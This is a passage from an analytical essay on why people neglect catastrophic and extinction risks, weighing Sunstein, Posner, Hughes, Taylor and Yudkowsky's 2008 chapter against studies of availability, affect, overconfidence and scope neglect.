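Sunstein used the term "probability neglect" for people's tendency, when an outcome arouses strong feelings, to focus on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. He drew on the same experiments by Rottenstreich and Hsee that Slovic and colleagues had cited. Probability neglect mostly produces excessive fear, because people respond to a vivid worst case the same way whether its probability is one in a million or one in a hundred. In his book *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein argued that people tend either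 to overreact to such cases or to neglect them altogether.

Sunstein (2006), in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change*, applied availability to global warming. Americans could easily recall the attacks of 11 September 2001, but few could name a disaster that they blamed on greenhouse gases. He thought that stronger American action would probably have to wait for incidents that seemed to show serious harm. He argued that people also roughly compare what a precaution would cost them with what they would gain, so they may ignore a danger because dealing with it looks expensive.

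If this account is right, people would neglect extinction most of the time because no incident brings it to mind. But they might overreact after a near miss, for example if an engineered virus escaped from a laboratory and killed a few hundred people. They would also pay attention to the most recent catastrophe, even if another were far larger. The account fits many cases, perhaps too many, since it can explain both panic and indifference.

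### Other essays in the 2008 volume

The cosmologist Martin Rees, in his foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, also thought that people fear some risks too much and others too little. He wrote that they fret about carcinogens in food and one-in-a-million train crashes, yet during the Cold War most were "in denial" about the far greater risk of dying in a nuclear catastrophe. He cited no studies, and availability does not easily explain his example, because nuclear war was constantly in the news and on film and was therefore easy to bring to mind. Denial suggests that people avoided thinking about it, which is similar to the dislike of depressing subjects that Bostrom mentioned.

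Bostrom and Ćirković's introduction to the volume has an example that better supports the availability explanation. They point out that the First World War almost completely overshadows the influenza of 1918 in most people's picture of history. The war directly killed about 19 million soldiers and civilians, and the influenza killed at least 20 to 50 million people. They suggest that people dreaded the influenza less partly because it killed only 2 or 3 per cent of those who caught it. They cite no psychological study for this.

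The 1918 influenza is a useful test because it happened, and was still within living memory in 2008. People who underrate pandemics therefore have precedents, though they may not remember them. The influenza also weakens the expectation that people will take a repeat of 1918 much more seriously than extinction, because it shows that a catastrophe can kill tens of millions and still leave later generations little to recall.

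Bostrom and Ćirković also worried that people who study dangers one at a time would focus on the one or two that had caught the public or expert imagination. They thought climate change received a disproportionate share of attention. They referred readers to Yudkowsky's chapter for the heuristics themselves, and thought anyone working seriously on such risks should know the biases it covers.

Ćirković's own chapter gives a non-psychological reason to distrust the historical record. Even if disasters that wipe out all life were common on planets like ours, anyone looking back over their planet's history would find none, because no one is left on the planets that had one. The absence of a past extinction is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Kates's flood-plain residents could have learned something from floods in a town upstream, but even a perfect memory of our own past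 would include no such disaster.

The sociologist James Hughes took his explanation from the history of religion. His *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* (2008) is about millennialism, the expectation that the present world will end and a perfect one will replace it. The risk research he cites is about culture, such as how egalitarians and individualists differ over handguns and nuclear power. He does not cite the death-estimate or risk-benefit studies. Slovic co-wrote one of the papers on culture, so the two kinds of research had an author in common.

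Hughes thought that catastrophic risks set off deeper biases than handguns do. He described four: excessive optimism about a coming utopia, excessive pessimism about a coming apocalypse, fatalism, and the belief that one leader or group has a special role in saving everyone. He argued that all four lead people to underestimate what they could achieve through politics. Many American evangelicals, for example, expect tribulations before Christ returns. They believe that nobody can change the timing or the outcome, and that the best they can do in the meantime is save souls.

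Someone with this belief may think catastrophe is certain and still do nothing to prevent it. A lack of remembered examples, which makes a danger seem improbable, cannot explain this inaction. Hughes's explanation can, but he does not indicate how many people behave this way, and his evidence is historical cases rather than measurements.

Hughes's account also overlaps with Sunstein's. Hughes complained that after September 2001 the Bush administration concentrated on bioterrorism at the expense of natural pandemics, which he considered more likely and more deadly. He blamed this partly on the millennial expectations of the religious right and of neo-conservatives. Availability would also explain the choice, because somebody had mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists that autumn.

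### Posner on ignorance and government

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago and a founder of the economic analysis of law, was more interested in what governments do. His *Catastrophe* (2004) covers psychological and cultural obstacles to understanding great dangers, as well as the costs and benefits of dealing with them. *The Big One*, Parson's (2007) review of the book, lists the four risks Posner examined most closely: asteroid impacts, a runaway reaction in a particle accelerator, climate change and bioterrorism. Posner believed all four deserved more thought and action than they were getting.

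Posner partly attributed the neglect to ignorance. According to *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a report of his talk at the research institute Resources for the Future (RFF), he said the public has a limited grasp of how gene splicing could help a terrorist. This differs from having no memory of such an attack, since a virologist who has never seen an engineered epidemic still knows how someone might start one. If ignorance is the problem, scientific education should reduce it even without a recent event to serve as a vivid example, and Posner's book discussed reforming science education.

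He also blamed institutions. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes him as lamenting that they fail to make up for the limitations of individual citizens. He especially criticized politicians who make claims with unwarranted confidence. A government can employ people to read the mortality statistics, so voters' bias doesn't have to shape policy. Anyone who explains government inaction by availability also has to explain why the experts did not correct the bias.

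Posner (2008), in *Public policy towards catastrophe*, his chapter for the Oxford volume, opens with the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. According to Bostrom and Ćirković's summary, he blamed politicians' short horizons, the many other demands on their attention, the expense of precautions, and each country's temptation to leave the work to others. These reasons don't depend on the studies of causes of death or of risk and benefit, because they don't require anyone to misjudge a probability.

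He also proposed dividing a government's yearly spending on preventing a disaster by the damage the disaster would do, as a rough measure of how seriously the government takes the risk. A government that spends $1 million a year to prevent a disaster that would cost $1 billion is acting as if the yearly chance were about 1 in 1,000. If the real chance seems higher, it may be spending too little.

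For example, NASA was then spending about $4 million a year on Spaceguard, a project to find 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. If a strike by one of them would cost $10 trillion, the figure Bostrom and Ćirković give for a clear case of global catastrophe, that spending implies a yearly chance of 1 in 2.5 million. In 2002 Bostrom estimated that such bodies strike about once every 500,000 years, a rate five times higher. But he and Ćirković warn that the method is only a first attempt. If $4 million pays for all the searching worth doing, spending more would be a waste however large the risk.

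### Elections, borders, descendants and insurers

A short term of office can discourage a politician from preparing for a disaster even when she judges the risk correctly. A disaster with a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year has a 63 per cent chance of happening at least once in a century, but only a 4 per cent chance during a four-year term. To pay for precautions now, she would have to raise taxes or use money she could have spent on schools, and one of her successors would probably get the benefit.

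This explanation predicts that neglect will depend on how long people expect to hold office. A permanent official should take more interest in the risk than an elected minister who remembers the same disasters. Ministers should also prefer precautions that bring benefits before the next election. A memory-based explanation predicts neither. But a flood does not change the length of terms of office, so they do not explain why people rush to buy insurance afterwards and then lose interest.

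Free-riding gives governments a different reason to hold back. Safety from a global catastrophe is a public good, because nobody can supply it to one country without supplying it to the rest. Suppose a system for detecting new viruses costs $10 billion and would be worth $1 billion to each of 50 countries. Together they would gain $40 billion by building it, but a country that built it alone would lose $9 billion. Bostrom expected markets to undersupply such goods for this reason. Posner added that small and poor countries may wait for large and rich ones to act, while the large ones may hold back to avoid rewarding this.

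If free-riding is the cause, countries should deal better with dangers that stay inside their borders than with equally likely and equally well-remembered dangers that cross them. Large countries should also do more than small ones. NASA's payments for Spaceguard fit this, since the United States is big enough to gain from the search even if nobody else contributes. But free-riding does not always prevent action. Bostrom and Ćirković describe the damage to the ozone layer as a problem well on its way to being solved, and use it as an example of a cheap and easy solution. No remembered ozone catastrophe prompted that action either.

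Some of the people who would lose most from a catastrophe have not yet been born. In his foreword, Rees says that the main harm from climate change lies a century or more ahead and asks how we should weigh the interests of future generations against our own. Economists usually reduce the value of a future harm by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 5 per cent a year, $1 trillion of damage a century from now counts as about $7.6 billion today, while at 1 per cent it counts as about $370 billion. People who agree about what will happen can therefore disagree about whether a precaution is worthwhile if they use different rates.

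Discounting therefore predicts that people will neglect a distant catastrophe much more than an identical one due next year, even though they remember neither. Someone who gives no weight to future people will also think the death of everyone only slightly worse than the death of 99 per cent. She may judge the probability of extinction perfectly and still see no reason to single it out. Whether she is mistaken is an ethical question, so discounting may not be a bias.

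Peter Taylor's chapter is about insurance. Insurers profit from covering small risks, and they ordinarily help to prevent losses, since a factory owner who installs sprinklers can get a lower premium. Bostrom and Ćirković report Taylor's view that private insurers can cover very little of the risk of global catastrophe, because of the scale and type of the losses. Suppose a company insures a million houses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. If the fires are independent, it can expect about 1,000 claims and set its premiums accordingly. If there is instead a 1 in 1,000 chance that all the houses burn together, it will usually have no claims but occasionally a million, which it can't pay. Extinction is even harder to insure against. Bostrom remarked that only a fool would bet on it, since nobody could collect the winnings.

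The homeowners turned down subsidised flood insurance, but Taylor argues that for the largest risks there may be no insurance on offer. Even if everyone remembered a catastrophe vividly and wanted cover, there would then be no premium from which they could judge the size of the danger, and no discount for reducing it. If Taylor is right, neglect should differ between disasters that insurers can afford to cover and those they can't, whatever people remember.

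Taylor also thought that analysts underestimate extreme events. They know how uncertain their models are, but are tempted to leave this uncertainty out because they cannot express it with statistical rigor. This professional caution makes their estimates too low even when no one relies on remembered examples.

He reported a 2005 survey in which the insurer Swiss Re asked executives of multinational companies what most worried them about their firms' finances. Computer-related risks came first, natural disasters seventh and terrorism tenth. When the World Economic Forum asked business leaders, economists and academics about risks to the world in 2007, they placed pandemics among the three with the highest potential death tolls. The respondents and questions differed, but the results suggest that someone can recognise a global danger and still have more pressing worries at work.

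The millennium bug allows a rough comparison of these explanations. In the late 1990s programmers warned that old software, which stored years as two digits, would read 2000 as 1900 and might shut down power stations and air traffic control. Hughes recounts that governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment, although nobody could remember such a failure. The lack of a precedent was therefore not enough to cause neglect in this case. Hughes partly credits millennial anxiety for the response, but the incentives were also unusually good, because the date was fixed and close, each company owned the computers that would fail, and a company that ignored the problem would suffer for it within a few years.

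## The 2008 chapter on memory and events without precedent

The argument that Yudkowsky made about dangers with no precedent takes up little more than a page of his chapter, under the heading "Availability". He did not number its steps, but there are five:

1. People judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily they can think of examples.
2. This leads them into errors about risk. People who estimated causes of death made large errors, which went with newspaper coverage.
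3. People on flood plains treat the floods they have lived through as the worst that can happen, and most people treat other hazards the same way.
4. Humanity has never experienced an extinction.
5. Risks of extinction therefore "may tend to be underestimated".

### Which step carries the conclusion

The conclusion that people neglect extinction depends on the flood evidence, although the death estimates come from much more careful measurement. If people take the worst event they remember for the worst that can happen, as the flood evidence suggests, they will ignore extinction, because nobody remembers one. The death estimates show that people misjudge causes of death roughly in line with what newspapers print. That is a reason to expect mistakes about extinction, but people could judge the risk too high or too low, so the conclusion is as well supported without the death estimates.

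Yudkowsky generalizes from floods to how most people respond to hazards in general, but he offers little evidence for such a broad claim. He quotes three short passages from Kates (1962), *Hazard and Choice Perception in Flood Plain Management*, a research paper from the University of Chicago's geography department, and adds findings on levees and on people's failure to buy flood insurance.

He describes some societies that are well protected against minor hazards and do nothing about major ones, and others that suffer minor hazards regularly and guard only against those. Nearly every society that has not had a major disaster fits one of these descriptions, so comparing towns that have levees with towns that don't could not test the claim. A better test would compare places that have had a great flood within living memory with similar places that haven't. Sunstein's remark that people on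 flood plains are more likely to have insurance after a recent flood is closer to this test, though he was not writing specifically about exceptional floods.

The flood evidence is mostly about concern and precautions, whereas the conclusion is about estimates. Floods, pandemics and asteroids come in all sizes, so a person can extrapolate from small ones to large ones or fail to. The evidence is also harder to apply to a machine intelligence escaping control, because in 2008 there was no obvious small version of that event.

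A slightly later section of the chapter gives better support for the third step. It discusses what the writer and former trader Nassim Taleb calls Black Swans, very rare events with very large effects. Taleb blamed people's failure to guard against them on availability and hindsight bias, the habit of thinking after an event that it was predictable. Yudkowsky gives the example of a financial instrument that earns $10 with 98 per cent probability and otherwise loses $1,000. It loses $10.20 on average, but a trader who uses it 24 times has a 62 per cent chance of never seeing a loss.

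His real example is the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose founders included two Nobel laureates in economics. In 1998 the markets moved in a way that the fund's historical model had given a negligible probability. The fund had borrowed $125 billion against $4.72 billion of its own money, and it lost more than $500 million in one day.

The fund's managers used a statistical model, so they did not need to recall anything. Like the flood-plain residents, they relied on a stretch of history that did not include the event. Arguably this mistake is not the availability heuristic, since people with a perfect archive of the same years would overlook an unprecedented flood just as easily.

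### From draft to print

Yudkowsky changed "people" to "most people" after the draft of August 2006, which made his claim about small and large hazards easier to defend. Engineers who plan for floods that nobody alive has seen are counterexamples to the draft but not to the printed version. The argument also no longer applies automatically to the specialists who advise governments.

The printed chapter also has a new footnote to the sentence about extinction. In it, Yudkowsky credits Ćirković with pointing out that the Toba eruption, around 73,000 BCE, may count as a near-extinction. He cites a 1998 paper by Ambrose for genetic evidence that only a few thousand people survived, perhaps fewer. He adds that the eruption is not in humanity's historical memory, because it happened before anyone could write.

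The footnote affects the fourth step. In the main text, Yudkowsky attributes the underestimate to humanity never having "encountered" an extinction. But if Ambrose was right, humanity came very close to one, and this affected nobody's estimates until scientists worked out what had happened. The argument depends on whether people remember an event, and Yudkowsky puts it that way at the end of the chapter, where he says people may not recall any past extinctions.

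The two versions have different consequences. Teaching cannot give people the experience of human extinction, but it can give them an example to recall, such as Toba. If recall is what matters, pupils taught about Toba should give higher estimates of the risk than pupils who have never heard of it. People already have some extinctions to recall, since most children know what happened to the dinosaurs. Whether this affects their view of human prospects depends on whether they see the dinosaurs as a precedent, and the availability heuristic alone does not explain which examples people treat as relevant.

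### Why people overestimated rare causes of death

Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimate rare causes of death. Extinction is presumably a rare event, so someone who knew only the second step might expect people to overestimate its risk. Even floods fit this pattern, since they killed 205 Americans a year, while the two groups of students who estimated the numbers directly gave averages of 863 and 627. This is consistent with Kates, because a person can overestimate how many people floods kill and still underestimate how high her own river can rise.

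Extinction, unlike the rare causes of death on the list, has never happened, but news reports may not be why the students overestimated those causes. The eight rarest causes that killed anyone, from vitamin poisoning to venomous bites, did not appear in the newspaper issues that Lichtenstein and colleagues searched, yet both groups of students overestimated all eight. Coverage of individual deaths in that newspaper therefore can't explain the overestimates. The students may simply have known that botulism and polio can kill, and the researchers had just given them a list of causes of death.

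Smallpox, which killed nobody in the United States, was the closest item on the list to an event that does not happen. The students' average estimates were 88 and 37 deaths a year. But smallpox had a long and terrible history, so people knew of its victims even though the current statistics showed none.

The study therefore included no event without a precedent, so its results can neither refute nor support Yudkowsky's conclusion. They also don't resolve the difficulty that people have very little room to underestimate a number close to zero. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, mention a model in which random error in people's probability estimates is enough to reproduce the overestimation of rare events, without any appeal to memory.

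The same thing could happen when somebody asks people for the probability of extinction. If the right answer is 0.1 per cent, a careless answer of 1 or 5 per cent is far too high, while the lowest possible answer is zero. People might then overestimate the risk when asked and otherwise never think about it, and their estimates would not reveal this neglect.

People do not always give low probabilities to events they have no memory of. In discussing the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of rating a detailed story as more probable than one of its parts, Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman with two groups of professional forecasters. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations.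 The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although the suspension alone must be at least as likely as the suspension and an invasion together.

No such suspension had happened during the Cold War, so the forecasters had no recent example to recall. A plausible story was enough to raise their estimates, which is consistent with Bostrom's good-story bias.

### A flood that most people never see

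A missing memory can affect how people estimate risk. Suppose 1,000 people each live beside a different river, and each river has a 1 in 500 chance of an enormous flood in any year. Each person estimates the yearly chance by dividing the number of enormous floods she remembers from the last 50 years by 50.

The probability that 50 years pass without such a flood is 0.998^50, or about 90 per cent. About 905 of the 1,000 people therefore estimate zero. Another 91 or so remember one flood and estimate 1 in 50, which is ten times too high. Four or five people remember at least two floods and overestimate by even more. Nobody gives the right answer, yet the average of all the estimates should be close to 1 in 500, because the large overestimates offset the zeros.

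This offers some protection in real life. The people who have seen the water talk to journalists and campaign for higher walls, and their neighbours in the next valley hear about it. (The rivers have to be separate because people in one town share a flood record, so that a whole town can be wrong together.)

Most people misjudge the risk of floods, but their average estimate is about right because those who remember a flood exaggerate the danger and offset those who underestimate it. Nobody remembers a human extinction, so the average estimate is zero whether the true chance is 1 in 500 or 1 in 500 million, and more years of experience can't correct it. This is the strongest version of Yudkowsky's argument, and it makes the difference between rare and unprecedented events important.

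The example depends, however, on people treating the frequency they remember as the true probability. They could instead use a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, which adds one to the number of occurrences and two to the number of years before dividing. Someone who has seen no flood in 50 years would then estimate 1 in 52, which is almost ten times too high. A person would estimate zero only by treating the absence of an event from a short record as proof that it can't happen.

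A longer record without catastrophe is stronger evidence that the risk is low. Humans have been around for at least 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 per cent chance of wiping them out in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be about two in a billion. Ćirković's point that survivors always look back on a history of survival weakens this reasoning but perhaps does not invalidate it.

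By contrast, in 2008 two or more countries had possessed nuclear weapons for only 59 years. Even if the risk of nuclear war between them had been 1 per cent a year, the chance of no such war in that time would have been 55 per cent. People who dismiss extinction by volcano because it has never happened therefore have a better argument than people who dismiss nuclear war on the same grounds. Most of the dangers that worried Yudkowsky came from technologies with an even shorter record, or none.

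### Learning from experience and from descriptions

Psychologists have tested something like the flood example in the laboratory. For *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues asked 100 students at the Technion in Haifa to choose between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two buttons with no description, and could press each as often as they liked to see sample outcomes before choosing one to play for money. Each student faced three of the six pairs.

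The problem most like a disaster offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average. Of the students who had read the odds, 36 per cent chose the gamble, compared with 72 per cent of those who had pressed the buttons. In all six problems, the students who learned from experience chose as if the rare outcome mattered less to them than to those who read about it, and the difference was statistically significant in five. Researchers call this the description–experience gap.

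One reason is that the students pressed the buttons only a few times, with a median of 15 presses for both buttons together. In a problem where one button gave a 10 per cent chance of winning 32 points, 18 of the 25 students never saw the prize. Across the six problems, 78 per cent saw the rare outcome less often than its probability predicts. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the gap may help explain why doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccination, while few doctors have seen it happen.

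Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe Fox and Hadar's 2006 objection that the gap comes from sampling error. If so, the students respond sensibly to what they have seen, but have seen too little. Barron and Ursino maintain that people still give rare events too little weight when sampling error is absent.

The disagreement matters less for human extinction, because no one's sample contains a case of it. But it affects whether "bias" is the right word. On Fox and Hadar's view, a person who ignores extinction might be reasoning well from a record that could not have contained one.

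Yudkowsky does not mention this research in his section on availability, although the 2004 paper was in print before he circulated his drafts. It helps his argument in one way, since it is direct evidence that people who rely on their own uneventful experience give rare disasters too little weight. But people learn about human extinction only through descriptions, such as a probability given in a book or lecture, and in the experiments descriptions led people to give rare events too much weight. This suggests that neglect should be worst among people who have never come across an estimate, and that people who have just read one may overreact.

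The overreaction may not last. Later experiments gave people both a description and feedback. Those choosing between a certain loss of 1 point and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20 preferred the certain loss at first, but came to favour the gamble after fewer than five rounds. A reader alarmed by a book about nuclear war might likewise become willing to accept the risk after a few years without a war.

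People can also neglect a danger without underestimating it. Barron and Yechiam had 24 Technion students choose 100 times between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15 per cent chance of losing 20. In the second half, they also asked after each choice how likely the large loss was in the next round. The students' average estimate was 27 per cent, though they had observed a rate of about 16 per cent. Yet they took the gamble in 80 per cent of these rounds. Fifteen of the 24 students overestimated the chance of the large loss but chose as if it were less likely than it was.

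The two options were equally good on average, so the students might just have preferred to gamble with losses. A second experiment makes this less likely, because another 40 students behaved much the same when some of them were playing for gains. The students' estimates were still related to their choices, since in most rounds of the first experiment those who thought a loss more likely tended to gamble less. Barron and Yechiam report a similar mismatch outside the laboratory. Immediately after a suicide bombing, people believed the risk had gone down but behaved more cautiously.

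This offers another way to reconcile the death estimates with the floods. The students in Oregon, who were giving estimates, and the people on flood plains, who were deciding how to live, could both have overestimated a rare danger on paper and done too little about it in practice. If people treat extinction the same way, Yudkowsky could be right that they act as if it won't happen and wrong that they underestimate its probability. But the Technion students saw the large loss 15 times in 100 rounds, so the experiment, like the study of causes of death, can't show what people do about an event that has never occurred.

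### Films recalled as precedents

In a later section of the chapter, on the influence of irrelevant information, Yudkowsky complains that news stories about artificial intelligence cite the *Terminator* films, in which machines wage war on humanity, as if they were documentaries. He suggests that journalists recall the film as they would a historical case, as something that has happened once and might well happen again, though he doesn't think they confuse fiction with fact. He calls this "generalization from fictional evidence" and describes it as a mixture of availability and anchoring.

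Yudkowsky's evidence comes from anchoring experiments. In the best known, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median answer was 25 per cent when the wheel stopped at 15 and 45 per cent when it stopped at 65. In another experiment, people estimated when Einstein first visited the United States after considering either 1215 or 1992, and these absurd dates influenced them as much as plausible ones. Yudkowsky asks how much greater the effect of a whole book or film must be.

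It might be greater, but the experiments do not show that it is. The wheel gave people a number immediately before they were asked for another on the same scale. *The Terminator* gives no probability, and most people who answer a question about AI have not just watched it. He cites no experiment in which watching a film changed anyone's forecast, and no count of the news stories.

The idea is also hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's argument about extinction. If people recall films as though they were history, they have plenty of precedents for the end of the world and should overestimate its probability. He partly answers this in his closing list of reasons for neglect, where he mentions films in which "the world ends up being saved". Films may lead people to expect both that machines will attack and that humanity will win.

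The net effect depends on the sizes of the two changes. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that machines will turn on people and a 50 per cent chance that humanity dies out if they do, so her overall estimate of extinction is 0.5 per cent. After years of science fiction, she puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent and the chance that humanity dies out if attacked at 2 per cent, and her overall estimate falls to 0.2 per cent. If the films had lowered the second chance only to 20 per cent, her overall estimate would have risen to 2 per cent. The psychology alone is not enough to establish which case is more realistic.

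Perhaps the stronger complaint is that people may plan for the wrong catastrophe, whether they overestimate or underestimate the overall risk. Yudkowsky cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thought the American government was guarding particular targets against terrorist plots that resembled films, at the expense of emergency services that could respond to any disaster. A film needs concrete details to be convincing, but each detail added to a forecast makes it less likely to come true.

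### Confidence in a wrong answer

People who misjudge causes of death are often very sure that they are right. In a 1977 study, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people to choose the more frequent of two causes of death and to state the odds that they had chosen correctly. Yudkowsky quotes a later summary of the results. People were reasonably accurate about their own chances at odds of up to 3 to 1. Beyond that, their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy:

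| Odds people gave that they were right | Correct answers if the odds were accurate | Actual correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | at least 99.9999% | 90% |

In one experiment, 30 per cent of respondents gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide kills more people than suicide, which is false. More than half of all answers in the experiment had odds that high. When Lichtenstein and colleagues asked students for direct estimates, the students on average put homicides only 13 or 26 per cent above suicides, depending on the group, which suggests that most people thought the two numbers were fairly close.

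If the same is true of extinction, people who think it impossible will be too sure to look for evidence against their view. That would help explain why a mistake lasts, but not why it would be an underestimate, since someone convinced that the world is about to end can be just as overconfident. Yudkowsky warned his readers not to use these findings only against their opponents. The results also depend on the questions asked. Homicide and suicide make a misleading pair, and psychologists later found that overconfidence can shrink, disappear or reverse with a different set of questions.

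Experts have the same problem. Yudkowsky describes a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it failed. Each also gave a range that he thought had a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it. Yudkowsky concludes that when an expert calls something "a million to one" without actuarial data or a precise and well-confirmed model, the real odds are probably more like 20 to 1.

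Events without precedent usually have no actuarial data. This makes the advice relevant to extinction, but it also makes the figure of 20 to 1 hard to take literally, and he says himself that it is not an exact conversion. If experts had dismissed 100 separate ways for the world to end at a million to one each, and the true odds against each had been 20 to 1, humanity would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of escaping all 100. Distrusting an expert's million to one is reasonable, but a study of homicides and suicides is no basis for choosing a replacement.

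## The 2008 chapter on feeling, large numbers and artificial intelligence

Yudkowsky's argument from affect begins with how little people know about technologies that don't exist yet. Someone who hears that tiny machines might one day repair damaged cells has no accident statistics and probably only a vague idea of how the machines would work. She forms an overall impression of the technology as good or bad, and judges both its benefits and its dangers by it. If she then hears that the machines could also clean polluted rivers, her impression improves and the dangers seem smaller, although she has learned nothing new about the dangers.

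Yudkowsky supports this with the experiments by Finucane and colleagues on risk and benefit, and with Ganzach's finding that financial analysts expected high returns and low risks from unfamiliar stocks they liked. In a footnote he suggests that a lack of information affected the analysts much as time pressure affected Finucane's students. People who think about nanotechnology are rarely in a hurry but, like the analysts, they lack information, so Ganzach's study fits their case better than Finucane's.

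### A change of mind about AI

Yudkowsky offers himself as an example. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the largest benefits from artificial intelligence, smaller ones from nanotechnology and the smallest from biotechnology. But he worried more about an engineered virus than about the misuse of nanotechnology, and AI gave him "not the least anxiety". After working through the problems in much more detail, he still ranked the benefits in about the same order but had reversed the order of his worries. The passage is almost unchanged from his draft of August 2006.

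His first opinions are what the affect heuristic predicts, though with only three technologies, a random ranking of the risks would exactly reverse the ranking of the benefits one time in six. He later grew more afraid of AI without thinking less of its benefits. If a single feeling still determined his judgements of both risk and benefit, his opinion of the benefits should have fallen. This resembles how Ganzach's analysts judged stocks they knew well, and it suggests that detailed study can separate the two judgements.

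Yudkowsky does not say what he believed about AI when it caused him no anxiety. He may have had a reason for his confidence, such as a theory that a very intelligent machine would also be kind. If so, a mistaken belief kept his estimate of the risk low, and the affect heuristic had little to do with it. One person's memory of his earlier opinions is not enough to show which explanation is right.

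The change of mind also doesn't show that his later view was right. He thought that more powerful technologies would naturally have more difficult risks, since a tool that can do more good can usually do more harm. That is a sensible starting point, but vaccines have saved a great many lives without becoming correspondingly dangerous. Someone who judges a technology's danger by its power alone has replaced one shortcut with another, and still has to examine the particular technology.

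### Which catastrophes the argument covers

The affect heuristic links people's estimates of risk to their estimates of benefit, but it does not determine how high their risk estimates are overall. Suppose a man rates the risks of three technologies at 2, 4 and 6 out of ten and their benefits at 8, 6 and 4. If he becomes more nervous about everything and adds 3 points to each risk, the inverse relation between risk and benefit is as strong as before. The heuristic therefore implies that people fear the technologies they like too little compared with the ones they dislike, but it gives no reason to think that they fear new technologies too little overall.

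If people underestimate the danger of a technology because they like it, they should overestimate the danger of things they dislike, such as engineered viruses, nuclear war and asteroid strikes. Slovic and colleagues had already used affect to explain the public's lasting fear of nuclear power.

A defender of the argument could answer that people judge the technology and give little thought to the disaster. A woman who hears the word "biotechnology" may think of insulin and cancer drugs, and so underestimate the chance that somebody will use it to make a virus. But if a pollster asks her about an engineered plague, she will feel very differently. Her answer would then depend on the wording of the question, and the heuristic would predict too little fear in one case and too much in the other. This defence doesn't work for asteroids and volcanoes, because no popular technology causes them.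 Affect can't explain the neglect of every catastrophe, and Yudkowsky applies this part of the argument only to technologies.

People can have good or bad feelings about AI. Somebody whose impression of it comes from *The Terminator* should overestimate its risks and underestimate its benefits. The argument fits enthusiasts much better. Yudkowsky had been one, and many of the people who received his drafts in 2006 hoped for great things from technology. An explanation that covers only enthusiasts is narrower than one that covers the public, but it may matter more in practice, because people who are excited about a technology are more likely to build it.

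### One bird and 200,000 birds

Yudkowsky also uses affect to explain scope neglect, the tendency to value preventing a harm at nearly the same amount however many victims it has. His main example is a survey about migrating birds that drown in uncovered ponds of waste oil. Three groups said how much extra tax they would pay to cover the ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People would therefore pay only 10 per cent more to save a hundred times as many birds.

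The survey grew out of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues collected questionnaires from 1,205 adults at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. Contingent valuation means asking people what they would pay for something that nobody sells, such as the survival of birds they will never see. Courts and officials could use the answers to decide how much a polluter owed. Exxon paid for the research, though one of the researchers later wrote that the company had not influenced the choice of topics. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that the method was too unreliable for assessing damages and said they had not determined why it failed.

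Yudkowsky took his explanation from *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999), which argued that the dollar amounts people offer in such surveys express attitudes more than economic preferences. In a passage he quotes, Kahneman and colleagues suggest that the question about birds makes many readers picture a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil. How people feel about that bird largely determines what they offer, and they picture much the same bird whether the survey mentions 2,000 or 200,000. By Yudkowsky's account, Kahneman and colleagues think that the number of victims arouses a smaller amount of feeling, which people add to their feeling about the picture rather than multiplying the two.

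Yudkowsky gives two other explanations that researchers have proposed. People may pay to feel that they have done something good, and stop once they are satisfied. Or they may have a rough sum in mind for "the environment" and give it in answer to any environmental question. Either would produce nearly equal payments even if nobody imagined a bird, so the survey result alone is not evidence for the affect heuristic. Yudkowsky prefers affect because he considers it the most widely accepted explanation.

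### From birds to people

Yudkowsky cites a 1995 paper on chlorinated drinking water by Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell to show that people neglect scope when human lives are at stake. When the stated risk rose about 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, the average amount people offered to pay rose about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. If each payment removed the risk for one person for one year, people were offering $945,000 per life saved at the lower risk and about $6,300 at the higher one.

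This study is a slightly awkward example, because people who drink the water may be paying for their own safety, and the study varied a small probability of death. The example of drowning birds is closer to the neglect of distant victims. Yudkowsky also mentions a 1996 study by Baron and Greene, in which saving ten times as many lives made no difference, and one by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, which found that people value lives on a roughly logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold increase in deaths adds the same amount of concern. On that scale, the drinking-water figures imply that people would pay about $4.10 more for each tenfold increase in risk, although two data points aren't enough to confirm that the scale fits.

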